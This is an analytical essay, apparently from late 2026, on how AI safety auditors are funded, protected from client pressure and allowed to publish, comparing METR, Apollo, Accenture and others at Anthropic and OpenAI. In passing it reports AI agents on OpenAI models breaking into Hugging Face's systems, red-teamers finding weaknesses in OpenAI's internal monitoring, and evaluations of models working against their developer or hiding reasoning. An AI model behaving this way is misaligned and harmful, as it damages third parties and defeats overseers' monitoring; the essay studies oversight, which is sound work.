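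Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether she reports it. A regulator could hide known weaknesses in a test version of a model and pay auditors partly by how many they found. This would reward skill and effort without requiring agreement on the final verdict. It would work only for weaknesses the regulator knew how to plant, and only if the developer couldn't tell the auditor where they were.

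Under both systems, the Gujarat plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. An AI developer could likewise tighten its monitoring for the week of an audit. Embedded evaluators reduce this problem because they stay longer, but long stays make it harder to assign someone new each time.

The number of auditors matters too. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. If only three organisations can examine the biological risks of an advanced model, a developer has a one-in-three chance of being assigned the most lenient one, and it will soon work with each of them again.

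### Rules for auditors whose clients still pay

Most proposals for AI audits accept that the developer will pay for now, and try to limit the damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed rules. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They would gain from a larger market for audits, though the rules would also bind them.

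Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because so many specialists have worked for AI developers that a complete ban might leave too few. For the same reason, a recent employee of the company could do a narrow technical job on the audit but shouldn't lead it. They also recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and strict limits on selling consultancy to a company under audit.

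An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its revenue. Rules in other fields often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15%, but AI has so few leading developers that these limits would be hard to meet. A firm that earned all its revenue equally from five developers would get 20% from each, and it would need seven to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

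They also say that an auditor's pay must never depend on her verdict, but they don't think this is enough, because she could still fear losing her next contract or her access. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

AEF-1, the first standard for evaluating the most advanced AI models, contains similar rules. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The disclosure rule implies that some dependence is allowed. Disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust a verdict, but it doesn't make an evaluator less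 afraid of losing her client.

Access needs its own rules, since a developer can punish an auditor without cutting her fee. It can answer questions slowly, supply an old version of the model or shorten the time she has. Brundage and colleagues recommend contracts with standard terms on access and reporting, quick mediation by an independent party, and a rule that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason. The last rule gives the auditor some power of her own, because a company no longer gains by withholding evidence if she is free to publish that it did so.

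### Grading independence

Calling an auditor "independent" hides how much independence she has. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale for audits of AI agents. Part of it grades who controls the auditor:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, with the same managers |
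| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

Two other scales, also from 0 to 3, cover whether the auditor relies on the same AI models and tools as the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for control, but if she uses an agent's own model to check it and relies on the agent's account of what it did, the audit gets a 0 overall.

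Using the lowest grade as the overall grade makes sense if someone who wants a false verdict can attack whichever part is weakest. But a large improvement in one part may then not change the overall grade. An auditor paid from an independent fund would still have an overall grade of 1 if her evidence consisted of logs that the developer could edit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would reveal. They assume that an outside auditor paid by the client reports 90% of the faults it detects, and that one appointed and paid by a third party reports all of them. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that 90% may be too high. Since 29% of all audits there falsely showed a reading within the limit, auditors must have hidden or missed at least 29% of the real breaches. Some of them probably never took the reading, though, so they failed to detect the breach as well as to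 report it.

### METR's money and Accenture's

Anthropic has dealt with two embedded evaluators with very different funding. On 18 September 2026 it announced that the consultancy Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

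Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it was doing this because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic announced the arrangement and its preference for a different one at the same time. Anthropic's candour is useful to readers, but it can still stop paying for the evaluators' work.

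The fee may matter less than Accenture's other business. El Financiero's *Anthropic no se fía de su propia IA* (2026) reports that Accenture and Anthropic signed a multi-year partnership in 2025 to train 30,000 people on Claude so they could help Accenture's clients use it. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product built on Claude. It also expected its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other important AI partners to more than double within a year. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be warning customers about a product their own colleagues sell.

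Accenture would probably pass a test that limits the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client. It is so large that Anthropic's fees are unlikely to reach 10% of its income, and it could survive losing them. Such a limit is designed for small audit firms and would miss a large firm whose sales depend on the audited product's reputation.

METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic has given the deepest access, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also can't accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, according to its donation page. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months, according to its *Updates* page. Refusing the companies' money hasn't prevented METR from working with them, since the same page lists work at both OpenAI and Anthropic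 in the autumn of 2026.

METR acknowledges that it still depends on the companies for access. Its donors can have interests too. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The rule on METR's donation page mentions employees but not investors, so it doesn't fully address that criticism. If METR published a list of its large donors and their holdings in AI companies, readers could judge its independence for themselves.

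The two evaluators can therefore fear different losses. If Anthropic ended both arrangements after an unfavourable verdict, Accenture would lose fees and perhaps a valuable business partner. METR would lose no income, but it could no longer do the work its donors pay for.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times quotes it, the letter sets three minimum conditions. Leading AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it in a way that depends on its findings.

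Accenture appears to fail the second condition. METR's funding rules are stricter than the letter's, which would allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee. Allowing this makes sense if donations can't support enough evaluators. Anthropic's planned spending alone averages $200 million a year, more than METR's commitments would total if it kept raising money at the same pace. But many Gujarat plants could also offer an auditor a fixed fee and hire someone else the next year, and a fixed fee alone doesn't make an auditor safe.

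### A common fund, and competition for clients

A common fund would let developers pay for audits without each paying its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, this came to about $10–50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would change companies after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

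The plan resembles the central fund in Gujarat, except that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. A company that supplied 40% of the fund could threaten to leave after an unfavourable report. The nonprofit would then be under the same pressure that individual auditors face now, and might start choosing assessors who caused less trouble. Compulsory contributions would prevent this, as would a reserve large enough to pay for several years of audits after any one company left.

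The sums also look small compared with what embedded evaluation now costs. A $50 million contribution is a quarter of what Anthropic expects to spend on it in an average year. A fund of that size might pay for outside tests of finished models, but probably not for teams working inside each company all year.

The objection to markets for auditing is that auditors who compete for clients will try to please them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, raises it against proposals for *independent verification organisations*, in which a government sets safety standards and licenses private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chooses to be certified gets some protection from lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed such a system.

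Scholl compares these bodies with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to another. A strict agency lost customers at once, whereas the penalty for lax ratings came years later and was too small to threaten the agency's survival. The agencies had government licences, but these didn't change the incentive to be lax.

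Scholl argues that some buyers of AI will prefer lenient audits, because they get the product's benefits while other people bear much of the risk. Customers therefore may not demand strict audits of AI, even though people who buy a building want it to meet the fire code.

He also sees a drawback to assigning auditors at random. It stops developers from shopping around, but it also removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors invent better tests. Without random assignment, he expects auditors to meet the government's minimum and compete on speed and cost.

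The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment doesn't have to end competition between auditors. Auditors there couldn't compete for plants, but in the second year they competed for bonuses, which the researchers based on accuracy. The reform needed an independent check on each auditor's work, and AI auditing doesn't yet have a good one. Until it does, random assignment would protect honest auditors without giving anybody much reason to improve.

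### What the law forbids a client to do

Changing who pays an auditor removes some reasons to please the client. The law can also punish clients for pressuring auditors, as the United States has done for company accounts since 2003. Under Rule 13b2-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a listed company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, may not coerce, manipulate or mislead its auditor if they should know that this could make the accounts seriously misleading. The rule applies even if the pressure fails. When the SEC adopted it, its examples of such pressure included offering an auditor a future job and threatening to cancel a contract.

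Only the SEC can enforce the ban, so an auditor can't use it to sue her client. A separate disclosure rule may help her more in practice. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any important recent disagreements with the former auditor. It must also give the former auditor a chance to say publicly whether that description is right. A company can still dismiss a strict auditor, but it must do so publicly. Neither rule covers an audit of an AI model's safety.

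Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines choose and pay their own auditors, but they must not hamper or unduly influence the audit, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor also can't sell the company other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. These rules might still allow an arrangement like Accenture's, which is mainly a partnership to sell the audited company's products to others.

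For AI models themselves, the nearest European equivalent is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 and signed by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators access to their models after release and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for good-faith testing or for publishing their findings. The code doesn't clearly stop a company from rejecting an evaluator's next application.

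European officials had not settled who counts as independent either. In its *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the European Commission asked experts what independence and qualifications the code should require of outside evaluators.

People who test models without an invitation also risk having the developer suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise by developers not to do either to anyone who tests in good faith and reports weaknesses responsibly. The European code's promise is similar but protects evaluators the company has already accepted, while the 2024 proposal was also meant to protect outsiders the company might prefer to keep away. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice, but want careless auditors to remain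 liable for harm.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What it forbids | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rules (United States) | Auditors of listed companies' accounts | Coercing or misleading the auditor | The audit report; any change of auditor and important recent disagreements |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Auditors of very large platforms and search engines | Hampering or unduly influencing the audit | The audit report, within three months of the platform receiving it, with confidential passages removed |
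| Code of practice (EU, voluntary) | Accepted evaluators of released AI models | Legal or technical retaliation for good-faith work | Whatever the evaluator publishes; the company can normally delay it for at most 30 business days |
| 2024 safe harbour (proposal) | Anyone testing AI models in good faith | Lawsuits and account suspensions | Weaknesses, after the developer has had time to respond |

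Another approach is to regulate the auditors. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help people avoid bad auditors, but a good auditor under pressure from her client needs someone she can report the client to.

All these protections work best against open retaliation, such as suing an evaluator or closing her account, because it leaves evidence. A developer that waits six months and gives the next contract to somebody else may leave none, and will usually have an innocent explanation. The vendors who dropped Google's raters, for example, could point to a project that was ending. If developers had to publish every change of auditor, with the auditor's own explanation of it, outsiders could at least look for a pattern.

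### When a government applies the pressure

Laws against retaliation rely on governments to enforce them, but governments sometimes retaliate themselves. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act. The others led organisations that monitor or campaign against hate and disinformation online: the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Global Disinformation Index and HateAid.

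Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that they had led organised efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions they disliked. They rejected this description. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was already living legally in the United States. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

None of the five was auditing an AI company, and the dispute was about speech on social media, so the case can't show how the United States would treat a foreign auditor who failed an American model. It shows that a government can directly punish people for their part in assessing or regulating its companies. No rule about fees or contracts would have helped them. An embedded evaluator from Europe would be particularly exposed, because she may need a visa to reach the developer's office.

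Hiding individual names is more useful against a foreign government than against a client, since the government doesn't automatically know who worked on an audit. An organisation could publish under its own name and keep its staff list private. But the American measures fell mostly on the heads of organisations, whose names are hard to hide. Having capable auditors in several countries would also help, because no single government could exclude them all.

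The danger also complicates Anthropic's preference for government money. In Gujarat the regulator worked with the researchers and wanted accurate reports. But a government that supplies an auditor's whole budget and wants a model cleared quickly can pressure her as effectively as a developer can. If four unconnected funders each supply a quarter of her budget, losing one will hurt, but she can keep working.

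## Auditors inside AI companies: who controls what is published

An auditor who can afford to lose a client may still be unable to tell the public why she thinks its model is dangerous. Most of what an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, and her contract limits how much of it she may publish. *Redaction* means removing specified passages from a report before publication. *Editorial control* is the audited company's power to change, delay or block an auditor's conclusions. A company that can only redact can't change a "fail" to a "pass", but it may be able to remove the evidence that would convince readers the "fail" is justified.

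### METR's earlier reports

METR, the nonprofit that now has a team inside Anthropic, has published reports under several sets of rules. In August 2025 it released an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 with some material removed. Lucas Sato of METR listed the omissions in an online comment: details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not verify this, but they could see that nothing on the list sounded central.

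Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR released, but not METR's conclusions. METR published the study in May 2026 and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise.

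Studying four companies together may also have made it harder for any one of them to withhold information. A company that refused to release something its three competitors had released would look bad, provided METR could name the company.

METR has also checked the redactions in Anthropic's own reports, which gives the public a second opinion on the missing passages from an organisation that has read them. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read the complete and redacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on what Anthropic had left out. METR (2026) did similar work on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria.

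An auditor who can read the private version of a report can notice when a public statement is accurate but unhelpful. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the company could plausibly exceed two overall. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's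 early warning threshold.

The clearest admission of pressure comes from an investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the break-in. Reuters reports that their researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps.

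OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

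Nobody has reported a threat from OpenAI. The researchers worried about losing future invitations, including from other companies. A rule that limits what a company can redact doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor who fears losing access can soften her own wording before the company reads a draft.

### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Yet two anonymous sources told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

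Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

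These replies are consistent with most of what the two people described. Anthropic spoke of its current conversations, which may have differed from those of 5 October, and it confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's denial concerned the full text, but a company doesn't need to approve the full text if it can veto enough passages. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If nearly everything an evaluator learns is confidential, such a clause gives the company something close to editorial control.

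The companies argue that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. This concern deserves some weight, because there are few specialists and they tend to work for several developers. One of Reuters' sources described two remedies under discussion. A company employee could watch the embedded team at work, or an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

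Both remedies would protect the company but put the evaluators at some disadvantage. An employee is unlikely to tell an auditor about a cover-up while a colleague from the security department listens. A ban on working at two companies would require more specialists. Five developers that each wanted a team of six would need 30 different people, and each person would depend more on a single company's goodwill.

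A trade secret may also be the fact that shows how dangerous a model is. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is better than its competitors and why it has begun to hide its reasoning. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies that control evaluators' access have leverage over what the evaluators report.

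### METR's placement at Anthropic

METR's placement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is closer to what Amodei had promised. The six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend. Customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

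METR may publish its analysis of the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing content. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

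Fixing the categories of removable information in advance helps because Anthropic has to choose them before it knows which findings will embarrass it. Suppose one category is "training methods", and METR discovers that staff ignored an alarm about a training run for three weeks. Anthropic could remove the description of the method, but it would have no grounds for removing how long staff ignored the alarm.

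The right to object gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, but only if METR is willing to use it. An evaluator who complained about every doubtful cut might damage a relationship she needs, so she would probably save her complaints for the worst ones. If Anthropic answered that a passage was dangerous to publish, readers couldn't tell who was right. Someone independent would have to read both versions, much as METR did with Anthropic's own risk reports. The mediation that Brundage and colleagues recommend for disputes over access could also cover disputes over redactions.

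Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR and invited it voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss an examiner whose findings it dislikes.

METR has accepted binding confidentiality agreements in return. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This fits METR's general practice of sorting the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed" (METR, 2026). The separation makes leaks less likely, which mostly benefits Anthropic, but it also means few of METR's own experts can check the team's reasoning for mistakes before publication.

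### An assessment with most of its evidence missing

METR was also working at Anthropic under looser redaction rules. From 12 August to 29 October it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information.

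METR had no difficulty publishing its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it could include models the company hadn't released.

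But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

The public evidence includes informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. Most of the data that METR relied on is not public.

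The right to describe redactions matters most when the company can choose what to cut. If an auditor has six worrying pieces of evidence about a model and four reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the worrying ones, her "fail" will look unreasonable. If she may say that her verdict rests mainly on redacted evidence, readers will know not to judge it by the five pieces they can see alone. Telling them whether the redacted evidence was worrying or reassuring would help them more.

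Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

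The argument about a roadmap is serious and doesn't rest only on self-interest. If the missing evidence includes a method that any well-funded developer could copy, publishing it might do more harm than the extra scrutiny would do good. But nobody outside the company can tell how many of the redactions that danger would justify if there were no commercial reason for them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why expert judgement is a poor substitute for published evidence in this field. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, some weeks before METR published its assessment. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant's short verdict is useful because readers know which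 rules the accountant applied. When there are no agreed rules, other researchers need the evidence so that they can argue about what it means. METR's assessment supports this, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

McCandlish said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it isn't evidence of how the October terms will operate. Those terms might have produced a fuller account, but Anthropic names training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the agreed categories include these subjects, the company could have removed much of the same evidence even under narrow categories.

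### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded evaluations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms. Each agreement starts from a fixed scope. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

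Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training didn't give the models a reason to work against OpenAI's intentions.
2. Strong tests don't provoke them into doing so.
3. They haven't tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limits, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

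A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI provides a formal *attestation*, a statement that the information is correct, or if Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on the test's scope.

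Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them.

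The table compares these terms with METR's two arrangements at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic: study of research speed | METR at Anthropic: October placement | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluators? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope? | Limited to one subject | METR chooses methods and criteria; Anthropic keeps some information off limits | Four claims agreed in advance | Agreed in advance; METR sets priorities within one training run |
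| Who may redact? | Anthropic, any non-public information | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI, confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Yes, and they can object publicly | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they are major, under OpenAI's standard practice |
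| Can insiders speak in confidence? | METR interviewed staff, but Anthropic could redact what they said | Anthropic encourages staff to talk openly; METR had asked for private interviews | OpenAI selects the staff; publication needs attestation or independent proof | OpenAI limits whom evaluators can talk to |

In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright. This power could matter more than redaction because it leaves no visible gap in the report. If a company rejects a researcher with a record of harsh findings, she never writes the passage the company would have wanted to cut.

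### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Critics say that the November agreements don't do this, and they are right. The evaluators leave after six weeks and have to ask OpenAI to select staff for them to talk to, whereas employees can usually message a colleague directly. The evaluators also have no access to Slack, as thezvi points out. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, while METR is allowed to report on whether Anthropic follows its own.

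OpenAI can reply that these are pilots, that the field has no standard terms for embedded evaluation, and that access to source code and training checkpoints is far more than outside testers used to get. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. They may well fulfil it, because the one-page accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. Altman's pledge was more specific than the accord. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer quoted by thezvi, calls the collaborations a reasonable first step towards better ones.

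OpenAI already knew METR, so the limits are hard to explain as caution about an unfamiliar evaluator. Anthropic, for example, gives new partners less access and less freedom to publish. But METR's *Featured Research* lists partnerships on OpenAI's models going back to GPT-4 in March 2023. In October 2026, METR also announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. After that, OpenAI gave METR one training run to assess. OpenAI may have been concerned about what METR would find or publish, or about security and the staff time a wider study would take.

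Goodfire's agreement is different. An evaluator who reports mainly to the company's own researchers and helps them fix their training does useful work, but that work is closer to consultancy than to an audit. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but if the offer returned, a possible sale at that price would be a far larger incentive than any fee.

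Mother Jones objects that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator. Different terms make sense where the work differs, since someone who studies a model's internal workings needs different data from someone who reviews its tests. Different terms on publication are harder to justify, because an evaluator who refuses a bad clause can expect to be told that another organisation has accepted it.

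Anthropic's terms don't give METR full employee-level access either. METR said in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Many employees who study a model's behaviour presumably know something about its architecture, which METR can see at Anthropic only by exception. Anthropic has also given these terms to only one organisation. The evaluators it pays directly, at Accenture, have not yet earned them.

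### Three dismissals and the people auditors rely on

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Korbak and Wang. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this.

After OpenAI announced the November agreements, all three publicly criticised them. They argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants, and that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

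Outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared, whether it included details of model designs, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had shared the same things with a friend at another company. No public evidence shows that their help with the Hugging Face report contributed to their dismissal. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but anyone can check their criticism of the November terms against the text Apollo has published. It is plausible, as thezvi suggests, that the dismissals will discourage other staff from helping auditors, but nobody has measured this effect.

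The sequence of events still shows that the employees involved had more to lose than METR. METR put its name to a report on one of OpenAI's worst incidents, and within three months it had signed a new agreement with the company. Whatever the reason, three of the employees closely involved with the report had lost their jobs by then.

An auditor might learn from logs that somebody turned off a monitor, but she needs such employees, who were in the room, to explain why. An employee gains nothing by explaining. If she has $2 million in unvested shares and future pay, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will identify and dismiss her, talking has an expected cost of $100,000. The auditor's own staff risk less, because if their organisation loses the contract, they will probably keep their jobs and work for another client.

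Apollo's attestation rule could increase that 5%. Suppose OpenAI has selected eight employees for Apollo to interview, and only two of them work on monitoring. One tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, the company can narrow the source to two people, even if Apollo never mentions a name. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish the refusal, but the employee has already risked being identified.

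The rule guards against employees who are mistaken, repeat rumours or hold grudges, and a formal statement from OpenAI gives readers someone to hold responsible if it proves false. The alternative, independent proof, is also better for the source. Apollo could treat what she said as a tip, search the monitoring records it is entitled to see, and publish the gap it found without asking OpenAI about any conversation. This works only for facts that leave a record Apollo can access, so it wouldn't work for a manager's remark that the team should stop writing things down.

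### Whom the secrecy protects

Most of the confidentiality in these agreements protects the companies. Redacting trade secrets, withholding the architecture, separating METR's teams and keeping Transluce's results on internal models private all limit what competitors, investors and the public can learn about Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of it also protects customers, who have a right to keep their chatbot conversations private from auditors, and the public, which benefits when reports omit information that would help someone build a more dangerous model.

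The company already knows who its auditors are, so their protection comes mainly from what they are allowed to make public. If Anthropic cuts too much from METR's report, or OpenAI refuses Apollo an attestation, the evaluator can tell readers, which does the company some harm. An embedded evaluator is therefore better off when everybody can see what the company did to her report, unlike a voter, whom a secret ballot protects by hiding her vote from anyone pressuring her.

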